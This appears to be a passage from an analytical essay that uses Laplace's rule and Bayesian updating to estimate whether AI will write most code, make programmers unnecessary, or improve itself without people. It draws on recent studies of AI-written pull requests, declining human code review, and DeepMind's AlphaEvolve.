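Suppose someone settles on six waves: the first compilers, 4GLs, CASE tools, knowledge-based assistants, model-driven architecture and low-code. None of them replaced programmers. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of success in the next case as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of past cases and *s* the number of successes. The formula follows from assuming that, before any cases are known, every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Six failures give 1/8, or 12.5%.

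Evidence about the new case then changes this figure. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. A probability of 1/8 is odds of 1 to 7. Evidence ten times more likely if the forecast is true raises the odds to 10 to 7, a probability of 10/17, or about 59%.

The table repeats the calculation for other classes and other strengths of evidence.

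| Past cases | No new evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier | Evidence 10 times likelier | Evidence 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 17% | 38% | 67% | 86% |
| 6 failures | 13% | 30% | 59% | 81% |
| 10 failures | 8% | 21% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 successes and 4 failures | 38% | 64% | 86% | 95% |

The starting figure halves if we count McKendrick's ten waves instead of Schwab's four. But the answer varies far more along each row than between the first three rows, so someone who has studied the new systems carefully has little reason to argue about how many old ones to count. The last row is for someone who asks whether a tool took over the coding it was meant for, and counts compilers and 4GLs as successes.

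The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. A common alternative to Laplace's, which gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 100%, gives 1/14, or about 7%, after six failures. Overlap among the six cases would raise the estimate. 4GLs, CASE tools and low-code platforms all generated forms, files and reports, and if the six cases amount to only three independent trials, Laplace's rule gives 20%.

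The evidence can also overlap. Two independent findings, each ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, would together raise a probability of 1/8 to 93%. But if a company reports that AI writes most of its code and that its developers submit twice as many changes, both reports reflect its adoption of the same tools, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count that adoption twice.

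Laplace's rule also assumes that every wave had the same chance of success, as if the tools never improved. No computer became chess champion until 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. A long run of failures is therefore consistent with success coming late or never coming.

### What has changed since the earlier waves

Earlier tools that wrote whole programs from a short request, such as Flash Fill and Amphion, worked in narrow fields, and experts had to adapt them to each new field. A language model can write a payroll calculation in COBOL and a web page in JavaScript without anyone redesigning it. This counts against the third premise, since narrowness was a main reason for the earlier failures.

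*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* argues from the theory of computation that generality should not help. For some simple formal languages, computer scientists expect any method that always finds a program meeting a specification to need about 2^*n* steps for a specification of size *n*, or some 10³⁰ steps for size 100. English can express everything these languages can, so English requests can't be easier in general.

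The theorems are correct, but they concern a method that must succeed on every possible specification. People face the same limit and still write programs, because most real specifications resemble ones that somebody has already solved, and because programmers test their work and accept some errors. The theorems rule out a perfect programmer, human or machine, but they do not rule out a machine that programs as well as a person.

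Mohammadi and colleagues raised a more practical objection in 2023. They expected AI to help only with writing small programs or adapting one member of a family of similar products, because people can't specify anything larger precisely enough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's codebase had about 6.5 million lines. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI (a pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it enters the shared code).

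AI now contributes to large systems, but in small pieces. The median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines. People had mostly already decided what the whole system should do, and a request for a small change to existing software leaves much less unspecified than a request for a new system. That part of the 2023 objection has held up better.

### Whether AI will write most code

The share of code that AI writes depends on who measures it and in what unit:

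- Alphabet reported in late 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code. The company chose the definition and published the result.
- *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million code submissions by about 160,000 developers. It estimated the American share at 29%.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of its period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. Developers can remove or never leave such traces, so this is a minimum.
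- The company that He and colleagues studied reached about 90% of pull requests, by its own label. It put no limits on how much its developers could spend on AI tools, and the researchers regard their results there as an upper bound for the industry.

The *Science* study also estimated that AI raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%, which is consistent with AI writing 29% of functions. If developers submit 100 functions a quarter without AI and 103.6 with it, then AI wrote about 30 of the 103.6 and people wrote about 74, so most of what AI wrote replaced code that people would have written anyway.

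Measurements of newer tools are much higher. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Those who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. If the average adopter still wrote as many lines by hand as before, AI would account for about 94% of their new total. Line counts tend to overstate AI's contribution, since an agent can add thousands of lines that someone later deletes.

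The record gives little reason to doubt that AI will write most code. FORTRAN made a comparable change within two years of its release. The closest match is the last row of the table, which shows a rise from almost nothing to 90% at one company within about a year. This is strong evidence, although the company was a favourable case rather than a typical one. A forecast still needs to specify a unit and a population. For example, "By the end of 2028, AI will write more than half of the lines that American companies add to their software" could be scored if someone collected a representative sample.

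### Whether programmers will become unnecessary

Demirer and colleagues studied how much of the extra code reached users. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, since many people who appear not to use AI now use it privately. For each pair, they compared how much the two developers' output had changed from its earlier level. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations of tools. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version for users.

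| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because later stages still need people. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work such as reviewing it.

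In a simplified version with a single stage, code and human effort start with equal weight. If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The old limit on savings from faster coding works in much the same way.

The figures probably overstate the effect on total software output, because they average each developer's percentage gain and the least active developers gained most. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by about 11%. The figure for releases is also biased, in a different way, because it leaves out people who had released nothing before they adopted the tools, such as an amateur who publishes her first app with an agent's help.

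Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and more of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps were poor or people were slow to find them, but the data don't show which. The data also don't cover enterprise software or software that companies write for themselves, which together employ many programmers.

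The company in He and colleagues' study sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

AI did not cause all of this rise. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, most of which built up with continued use. Two stricter methods give only 14% and 18%, and the second could be due to chance. The researchers think those methods attribute gains from AI to general changes over time. The gain was about 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older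 ones.

The added work went to reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Similarly, in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

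Some of this supports Welsh's view. If AI takes over reviewing as well as coding, the human effort in Demirer's model shrinks and the limit rises. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not grow, which is some evidence that lighter review did no immediate harm. But the reversal rate does not capture security holes, gradual decay of the code or unwanted features, and a company that reviews less closely may also notice fewer of its mistakes.

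The company also shows no sign of needing fewer people. If total pull requests tripled while pull requests per active developer doubled, about 1.5 times as many people were submitting them. Some of the new submitters were probably managers who had written little code before, since managers had the largest gain of any group.

The past record deserves real weight in judging Welsh's forecast that programmers will become unnecessary. Compilers also took over most coding, and the occupation grew for decades afterwards, so most of the new evidence would look the same whether or not the forecast is right. If that evidence is only 1.5 times as likely when the forecast is right as when it is wrong, it raises the forecast's probability from 1/8 to about 18%. That figure is for the disappearance of the whole occupation, with no date specified. A large fall in the number of jobs is more likely, and depends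 partly on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper.

The estimate could rise much further if a group of companies released more software every year with fewer developers and without moving the work abroad. Feng and colleagues' panel expected people to keep specifying what they want from software and judging whether the result suits its purpose. If the companies also handed those tasks to AI, the usual explanation for the earlier failures would no longer apply.

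### Whether AI will improve itself without people

EURISKO and the seed AI plans are an even smaller set of cases. The programs were too weak at design to be much of a guide to current systems, but the missed dates are better evidence. A laboratory that sets a date for a self-improving system today should expect to need longer.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind gave an early modern example of AI helping to improve its own training. Its system AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version, scores it and builds on the best. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

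People chose the calculation, wrote the test that scored each version and decided to use the result. A fast automatic score was also a condition of Flash Fill's success, and much of AI research lacks one because testing a new training method can take weeks and a great deal of computing power. A 1% saving is also far from an intelligence explosion. Ten in a row would cut training time by about 10%, and would amount to recursive self-improvement only if each one made the next easier to find.

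Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a laboratory's research AI leads, because the laboratories' main code is private. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could therefore examine only what AI developers publish. It found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

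Review may be falling because the systems make fewer mistakes, or because researchers don't have time to read so much code. The first explanation would mean that people are becoming less necessary to AI research, while the second would mean only that they are becoming less informed about it. Counts of review comments are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them can also be unreliable. In a randomised trial by the research group METR in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date. But the gap between impression and measurement is still a reason to treat a laboratory's estimate of AI's share of its research with care, especially if the staff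 or the models themselves supply the ratings.

Lenat never tested how much EURISKO's results depended on human help, but a laboratory could run that test on a current AI system. It could give the system the same research goal and computing budget several times, allow 100 hours of human help in one run, 10 in another and none in a third, and have outsiders measure the results. If the run without help did about as well as the others, and a successor built from its results did better still, the past failures would be little reason to doubt current forecasts.
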